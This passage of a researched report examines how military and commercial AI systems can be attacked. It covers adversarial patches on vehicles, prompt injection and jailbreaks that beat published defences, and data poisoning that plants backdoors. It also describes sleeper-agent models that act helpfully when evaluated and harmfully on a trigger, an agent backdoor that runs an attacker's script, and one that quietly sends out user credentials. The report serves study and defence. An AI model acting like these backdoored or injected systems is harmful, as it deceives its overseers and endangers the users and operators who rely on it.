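Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where:

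R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the noise is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof relies on the large overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacker's slightly shifted version. A classifier that labelled 90% of the first cloud "tank" must therefore give that label to much of the second. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even for that classifier, the share of "tank" labels is Φ(1.28 − shift/σ). With σ = 0.5, the share is 75% after a shift of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where "tank" loses its majority. In practice, engineers estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies,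 so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that they choose in advance.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change 1,000 pixels by about 5 brightness levels each, out of 255. A printed patch that changes the same 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each makes a change of about 12.4, or 19 times the radius.

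The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a patch like that. It also doesn't cover a camouflage net, mud on the bodywork, smoke, or a different camera angle, each of which changes many pixels by a lot. It doesn't help against a decoy, because the decoy's image needs no altering. The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it can certify "bus" if the model mistook the tank for a bus to begin with.

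Robustness also reduced ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large standard photo collection, the best version for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and both right and certified on 49%. For a radius of 3, the best version's figures were 44% and 12%. These results are from 2019, and a classifier that copes better with noise would raise them. Certifying an image against a change as large as splashed paint would still take an enormous improvement.

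### Defences that failed against new attacks

Most defences come without a proof that they work, and their record is poor. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that had just been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and new attacks circumvented seven. Several had seemed strong because they made gradients hard to compute, which stopped the usual attack but left the model's errors in place.

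Language models are also vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model acts on that text as if its user had written it. An attacker could use this to make an assistant forward private files, for instance. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is limited by how much text the attacker can get in front of the model, and in military intelligence that is a lot. An AI agent that summarises captured documents, intercepted messages and social media posts routinely reads text written by the enemy.

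Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The defences' creators had mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or with generic programs that search for attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

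Two of the defences help the model tell which text comes from its user. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. A third defence trains the model to resist injected instructions. Its creators had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the rate under adaptive attack was 96%. Filters that screen text for attacks did little better, although one limited the success rate to 71%.

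Some of these attackers had advantages that an enemy might lack. For example, the search program saw the filter's confidence score after every attempt to get past it. But more than 500 people took part in an open contest, often with limited feedback, and together they broke every defence in every scenario they faced. On a subset that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people, collectively, 100%. A vendor that runs only automated attacks will therefore miss some attacks that people would find.

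The rates date from October 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the underlying models, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often prompt injection works on a current system. The gap between 1% and 95% is more durable evidence, because the model and the defence were the same in both tests and only the attacker's effort changed. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, since they need few resources and stop unsophisticated attempts.

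### Would a real enemy bother?

Critics of this research make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that laboratory attacks are impractical in the field, which would make models safer than the research implies. The second is that attackers don't need them because simpler methods work just as well, which would mean that models are no safer and that an enemy needs less skill to defeat them.

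Zhang and colleagues make both arguments. To support the first, they put printed patches on a Jeep and drove it around a desert property while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work at the distances at which military aircraft operate.

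They add that even a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would let the detector spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. The average is correct, but the frames aren't independent. A patch seen from the same angle in the same light will tend to fail or succeed for many frames in a row, so the detector might miss the vehicle for minutes and then spot it for a few seconds.

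Their evidence for the second argument comes from a speaker-identification program that was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56% and a slightly lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the optimised attack was designed to fool transcription software. Still, an attacker who can reduce accuracy to 32% by lowering the sampling rate has little reason to hire machine-learning experts to develop an optimised attack.

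Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion about cybercrime. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. A security company then gave them about 9,000 phishing pages, all from a single month, that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and several of those they examined closely used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

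This evidence can miss successful attacks. Incident databases contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they have not settled whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)." Phishers also want many victims at low cost, whereas a state hiding one missile launcher may be willing to fund weeks of work.

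*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model or easily query it, and recommends against expensive defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that attackers who never compute a gradient can still try random changes and keep the ones that help. This seems largely right, because the optimisation problem is the same whichever way someone solves it, including by putting wet netting over an engine.

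An enemy could also break into the computer that runs the model instead of manipulating the model's inputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes this as often more practical than a mathematical attack, provided the attacker can get in. The National Academies agree that ordinary cyber threats often dominate, but they warn that physical deception remains possible however good the network's defences are. Painting a truck to mislead the model, for example, requires no access to the network.

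### Patches on real and model vehicles

More recent evidence on vehicles only partly supports RAND. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results, credited to an earlier study, for printed patches on and around real cars. Cameras filmed the cars from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Patches about 1.2 metres wide on the roof reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. If a system reports only detections that score above 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 would be missed at the low end of that range (0.18) but still detected at the high end (0.68).

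These patches worked at twice the altitude at which RAND's stopped working, so 100 feet is not a fixed limit. The limit depends on how much ground each pixel covers. If a pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, a patch two metres wide spans about 36 pixels, whether the camera is low with a cheap lens or high with an expensive one. Better cameras help the detector, but they also capture the attacker's pattern in more detail.

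The most careful recent test is less favourable to attackers. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested decals designed for a particular printer and sized to fit a vehicle's flat upper surface. In simulation, the attack's success rate against a model that labels every pixel fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera was almost directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. Restricting the decal to printable colours made the attack stronger against three of the six models of this type.

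They then photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without the decals, and ran the photographs through an object detector, a type of model that had largely resisted the decals in simulation. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated altitude range, but succeeded once in a closer photograph outside it. The 21 failures don't exclude the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted, because even at a true rate of 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − 0.133)²¹, or 5%.

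*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports more success with whole-vehicle camouflage, tested on 3D-printed cars 18 centimetres long in front of projected scenes. The detector's confidence stayed below 0.55 with one kind of camouflage and below 0.22 with another. The sample was small, and the tabletop tests had no haze, vibration or dust.

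These tests used cars seen from above, and results may differ for other targets. Shrestha and colleagues cite research on aircraft, which vary so much in size that a patch small enough for a small one has too little effect on a large one. RAND did think large patches were feasible, but only for big objects that stay still for days, such as a parked bomber. A patch also has to fool every sensor that observes the target, and a printed pattern has no effect on radar. In RAND's simulation, metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar model's precision score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%.

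Woo and Lee's digital tests support the claim that optimisation is often unnecessary. An unoptimised control patch on the roof lowered the detector's precision score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6%. Most of the drop came from having any patch there at all, although optimisation made a much bigger difference to the detector's confidence. Shrestha and colleagues similarly found that half to nine-tenths of their decals' raw success against detectors came from simply having an object of that size there.

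The trials suggest that printed patches can hide a moving vehicle from a drone, but not reliably, and that they work poorly from high altitude. Patches work best when tailored to one exact view, which is hard to do on a battlefield because the defender chooses where the camera goes. Shrestha and colleagues' printable patches succeeded on all 24 simulated images when they designed a separate patch for each, compared with 42% for a single patch that had to work everywhere.

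Language models are more exposed than systems that rely on sensors. An email reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, with no printer, lens or 60 metres of air to distort it. RAND's reassurance concerns objects hidden from sensors, so it doesn't apply to an agent that reads documents.

### What an average-case score is worth

Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles in a representative test, and the enemy puts patches on 30% of its vehicles. If the detector misses 13% of the patched vehicles, its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 13% = 7.4%. If it misses 90% of them, the overall rate is 30.5%. The enemy decides how many vehicles carry patches, and the dispute over realism is about whether the miss rate on those vehicles is closer to 13% or 90%.

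The 5% still matters because it measures how the detector handles vehicles that the enemy can't or doesn't bother to alter, which may be most of them. A detector that fails on ordinary trucks is useless whether or not anyone attacks it. But choosing a detector by this score can mean choosing the wrong one, as the wet-netting example showed. Cohen and colleagues tested several smoothed classifiers, and the one with the best ordinary accuracy in their summary was the best choice only for the smallest changes to the input.

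Adding attacks to the test set provides limited assurance. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly drawn images, testers can calculate a statistical upper limit on its error rate for similar images. Withstanding 1,000 attacks gives no such limit for the next attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random and may know which 1,000 failed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators can do no more than try hard to break a defence and fail. How much confidence this justifies depends on who tried, what access they had, how long they spent and what changes they could make. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether a 2% attack success rate reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

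## Training data an adversary can alter

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Unlike an evasion attacker, a poisoner acts before training, sometimes years before, and the developer's own training run builds the flaw into the model.

The crudest attacks try to make a model worse at everything, for instance by mislabelling thousands of pictures so that a vehicle detector becomes unreliable. Held-out tests will usually catch this, because the error rate rises on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack causes one chosen mistake. The detector might work well on everything except one type of missile launcher, which it labels as a crane. Testers will notice only if they have enough pictures of that launcher. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a detector might find the launcher every time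 unless the crew has painted a small yellow triangle on its roof. Testers who don't know about the triangle would have no reason to test for it.

### Ways in

Developers pretrain large language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, but an attacker also has to get the right page into the right dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In one, the attacker exploits the fact that many image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user had to download the pictures for themselves. Some of the domains had expired, and an attacker could buy them and serve different pictures. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two very large datasets for $60, or between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets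 studied for $1,000.

Their other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

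An attacker doesn't have to own a page or edit an encyclopedia, because many sites let strangers comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting their own. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters used for one open dataset. The chance that a given page carries the poison into training is therefore:

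0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to try to poison about 190,000, which automated commenting software could do. Graf and colleagues didn't post on real sites, where spam protection would block some of the attempts.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of examples, which they often pay contractors to write or label. An adversary could infiltrate a contractor, although researchers have studied this less than web poisoning. Military vision models also depend on labellers. Some of the service members who labelled Maven's early images scrawled expletives on them. They weren't saboteurs, but a saboteur in the same job could have mislabelled a few hundred launchers.

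Many chatbots also search the web or a private archive when a user asks a question, and the model reads the results before answering. A false document planted in either source misleads the model without changing its weights. If the document contains instructions rather than false claims, the attack is called prompt injection.

Armies also train models on data from their own sensors, and the enemy controls much of what those sensors record. The Americans who retrained Maven's algorithms on satellite pictures of the Russian column had to assume that the vehicles were what they appeared to be. An enemy that expects retraining could leave decoys in view for weeks, or drive real launchers around under civilian tarpaulins until the algorithm learns to classify them as ordinary lorries. This is conjecture and not a documented case. The enemy would not need to hack anything, and the model would be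 trained on unaltered pictures of staged scenes.

### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more text, as is normal.

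The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The backdoor was intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly garbled.

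The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

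If the attack had needed 0.1% of the data, the share that earlier researchers used, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens would have taken 6.5 million, so size would have protected large models. Because the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250. Percentages can also falsely reassure buyers. A vendor might truthfully report that 99.999% of its 260 billion tokens are clean, but the remaining 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, six times as many as this attack used.

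Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave an open model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. How often the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The 250 figure applies to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, though people often cite it as if it applied to any backdoor. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any fine-tuning. A model that starts producing gibberish is a nuisance, and its users will notice. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers kept training the models on clean text. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text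 before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed such gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that would be useful to a spy. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, one memorised command lets the attacker do almost anything on the machine.

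The researchers compared two triggers. One was an odd string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers without the attacker planting anything. They gave the largest agent 32 attempts at each test prompt. It produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the punctuation. The file-path figure was only 13.1% for the smallest model, so the larger models were easier to poison.

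The form of the poison also mattered. Fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger achieved only 3.2% with the file path. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software fix. This makes filtering the data harder, because a fake transcript is much easier to spot than a routine note.

This result doesn't show that the 250-document finding also holds for commands. At a rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, the punctuation trigger worked on 20% of prompts. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times what was enough for gibberish, it worked on 1.4% in a single training run. They didn't test the file-path trigger with so few documents. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can reliably make an agent act on an attacker's behalf.

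Planted opinions seem to fade with fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data increased the preference for the favoured company by 19 points before fine-tuning but only 2.6 points afterwards. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. That would explain why planted opinions fade while triggers persist, since ordinary fine-tuning includes plenty of comparisons and opinions but hardly ever the trigger. Both teams worked with small models, and they disagree about whether the effect of poison that survives fine-tuning grows or shrinks with model size, so we can't reliably extrapolate from their results to the models the Pentagon buys.

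### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command. A buyer comparing the models on ordinary inputs would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input out of ten million. A tester who runs 100,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. If the model makes no mistakes on those inputs, the tester can report with 95% confidence that its average-case error is below 0.003%. That report would be correct even if the model failed every time an enemy supplied the trigger. Unlike the crews with wet netting, this enemy doesn't have to discover the weak spot, because it created it by altering the training data.

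Red teaming can expose a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger. Ten random lowercase letters can form about 141 trillion strings, so a tester has virtually no chance of guessing the right one. Triggers that occur naturally are more convenient for the attacker but are also easier to find. A tester who copied the real machine's file names into the test would probably have set off the file-path backdoor within minutes.

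Testers have to watch both what an agent does and what it tells the user. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that activates when the system date is 2026. The agent then makes one extra call that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, but its visible answer doesn't change. A tester could catch this by setting the clock forward and logging every call, but not by grading the answers alone.

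### Removing and detecting backdoors

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published an experiment on "sleeper agents", testing whether standard safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how they trained language models to behave helpfully under evaluation but harmfully when a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the model's standing instructions. They then tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training.

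The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then appeared less often in tests but remained, so the models looked safer than they were.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, with full control over the models, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one. It does give reason to doubt that a vendor's usual safety training will remove whatever was introduced earlier, and Hu and colleagues have since shown the same for a backdoor introduced through pretraining data.

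Later work on detection is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from the model itself. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The largest model in the trial had 14 billion parameters.

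The same review covers probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled tests on sleeper agents, they scored a case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Probes are better suited to flagging misbehaviour in a deployed model than to acceptance testing, because they have nothing to detect until the trigger appears. A specialised form of adversarial training also made backdoors easier to remove, even when the engineers didn't know the trigger.

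Some methods find clues to a backdoor's trigger rather than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" when applied to a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator would know where to look next.

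A scanner that misses 5 backdoors in 41 is still worth running. If a buyer believes one model in 100 has a backdoor, a clean scan lowers the chance to roughly one in 800. This assumes the backdoor resembles those in the trial. An adversary who can obtain the scanner will keep changing the backdoor until the scan is clean, just as adaptive attackers got past defences against prompt injection.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of deep networks, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with access to every weight. A buyer who distrusts the trainer therefore can't rely on inspecting the model. The proof applies to a dishonest trainer, not to an outsider who slips documents into an honest trainer's data.

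### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected poisoning attempt outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, at least 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

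NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. In May the company put the failure rate at 24%, which also counts cases where the chatbot did not respond.

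Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, got a very different result. They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times from two countries, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting against the chatbots some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

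All 416 answers in their own study came from the same 13 questions on a single day, so the 5% could easily have been different with other questions. But the results suggest why the audits disagree. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids, and argue that a chatbot will use whatever its search returns when there are no better sources.

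Two audits support this. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage, and each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its assessed answers. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from four AI search assistants. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. But only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly.

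None of these audits shows that anyone has poisoned a model's training. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, it has usually found the page through a search. Even NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". A tester would have to switch off search and ask again to find out whether a false claim is in the model's weights. The remedy depends on the answer, because a vendor can block a website from its search results in an afternoon but has to retrain a model to change what it learned.

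An adversary can use data voids for manipulation, though the Harvard study's title contrasts the two. If Russia invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia, its own websites will be the only ones covering it. The think tank Demos found that propagandists plant false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). An intelligence analyst is much more likely than a voter to ask about the laboratory, since most of an analyst's job involves narrow questions about poorly covered places.

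There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in an open training dataset matched media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. They also trained an existing model further on such media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where no effect would give about 50%. These documents came at the end of training, with no later data to dilute them, so the 6,400 figure isn't comparable with the 250 in the gibberish experiment.

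The problem could be worse in smaller languages. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). This influence needs no trigger, and a tester who speaks the language can look for it, but a military that tests its models only in English won't see it.

### Would an attack on a military model succeed?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still doubt that an enemy could poison a military model. Careful developers record where their data came from and filter out the worst of it. The attacker also has to create the poisoned data long before anyone uses the model, without knowing which model an army will choose or what the army will use it for.

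Official guidance relies heavily on keeping records. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA with the FBI and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises organisations to track where their data came from and who has handled it. It also advises them to store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and to have people sign their revisions. Hashes would have stopped the $60 attack, because a swapped picture would not match the hash recorded for the original. They can't help if the page was already poisoned when the collector first saved it.

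The NSA acknowledges that nobody can assume web-scale datasets are free of malicious content. It wants developers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A vendor could honestly certify this with 250 poisoned documents in its dataset, as long as it didn't know about them. The agency also notes that a picture's provenance records don't establish whether its content is true. A photo of a staged column of tanks could have accurate records.

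Filtering by source has similar gaps. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded the Pravda network's domains from its training data, a sensible precaution that takes little effort. But *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most documents supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carry such material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also documents Pravda articles used as sources on Wikipedia. A filter that misses some documents can still be useful against propaganda, where volume matters, but it has to catch nearly all the malicious documents to stop a backdoor that needs only 250.

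Not knowing how a future model will be built or used is less of an obstacle to an attacker than it seems, though it is a better reason for doubt. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker knew nothing about the model's design or later training, and the file-path trigger worked even on paths absent from the poisoned data. An adversary could build a trigger in advance around names the Pentagon has made public, such as Maven or GenAI.mil.

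Planning what the backdoor should do is harder. A backdoor that downloads a script from a public server achieves nothing on a classified network with no internet connection, and Hu and colleagues haven't shown that a poisoner can plant commands that adapt to the machine they run on. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish would work on any network, but operators would see the gibberish and stop using the model. An outsider who poisons web data therefore has a more realistic chance against an agent with internet access than against a targeting system on a closed network.

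The sceptic's argument is weakest for the data that armies collect themselves. Neither someone who labels pictures of missile launchers for the Pentagon nor an enemy that parks decoys under a satellite's path has to predict what the model will be for. These datasets are also far smaller than the web, and at least in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the number of clean ones. The Pentagon does have one advantage here, because it can find out who handled each picture and have a second person check the label.

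## How much failure a deployment can accept

No test will find every poisoned document or every way to fool a model with a camouflage net, so anyone who deploys a model accepts some failures. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must change or withhold the system. Software companies and armed forces both set thresholds, but they measure different things.

### Failed requests and mishaps

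Companies often set this threshold as an error budget, which Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. If a product team decides that a service should answer 99.999% of its queries each quarter, the budget is the remaining 0.001%. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers can keep releasing new versions until the budget runs out, and then they stop releasing and work on reliability.

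Google doesn't want its teams to exceed their reliability target by much, because the effort could have gone into new features. It also compares the cost of an improvement with the revenue it would add. If a service earns $1 million, raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in another $900, so the company shouldn't spend more than $900 on the improvement.

This makes sense when a failed query delays someone by a few seconds and failures are much alike. Google treats other failures differently. Its engineers quickly fix an address book bug that hides people's profile pictures, but if a bug shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down.

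The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, counts mishaps, which are events that unintentionally cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard's full text, has engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. The worst category, "catastrophic", includes anything that could kill even one person. A matrix then converts each pair into a risk level:

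| Probability of the mishap | Risk level if it could kill someone |
|---|---|
| 0.1% or more ("occasional", "probable" or "frequent") | High |
| From one in a million up to 0.1% ("remote") | Serious |
| Below one in a million ("improbable") | Medium |

Under the Air Force's system safety standard, a hazard that could kill someone never counts as low risk unless engineers eliminate it. The current version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended edition with the same scope.

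The one-in-a-million figure is a convention, not the result of a calculation. A committee chose the numbers, according to *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 presentation by McAllister and Turner, an Air Force official and a Raytheon employee. The figure came from the munitions world, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'". A different convention might suit AI better.

The risk level also depends on the unit over which engineers measure probability. The standard allows them to count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour or year of service, for example. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 detections an hour and one fatal error in every two million detections. The risk is medium if engineers measure it per detection, because a fatal error on any one detection is improbable, but high if they measure it per hour, because the probability is then 0.5%.

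Under the standard's guidance on software, the risk from a fault depends on how many safeguards remain. If the fault can lead directly to a death, the risk is high. If one independent safeguard or human action could still prevent the death, the risk is serious. With three such safeguards or actions, the risk is low. On this scale, a targeting model is a serious risk if only a single analyst can catch its mistakes. Where a hazard can kill, the standard also advises against relying only on training and procedures, such as telling analysts to double-check the model.

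### Assessing a risk and accepting it

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation, and it sets no maximum. The official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a user representative must agree if the risk is serious or high.

Estimating a risk is different from deciding whether to take it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this distinction to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then leave the decision to society. He regarded giving experts the power to decide as a sign of autocracy.

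Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies now decide how many deaths are acceptable. Evidence of safety means little until someone has decided how safe a system must be, and no public body has done so for AI. Companies have therefore written their own frameworks, which promise, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" but don't attach a probability to the promise. The companies also invoke a race with China to justify taking more risk.

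Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power during the Cold War, when there was also an arms race. Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, and they say regulators, elected representatives and experts deliberated over such thresholds. They want public bodies to do the same for AI, though they concede that such deliberation can take years or decades.

They are right to complain about missing numbers, because nobody can test a system against "catastrophe". They are less convincing about who decides how much failure is acceptable, at least in the United States. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *Off Target*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS). Government officials made that decision, and in the dispute over Claude, the vendor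 wanted tighter limits.

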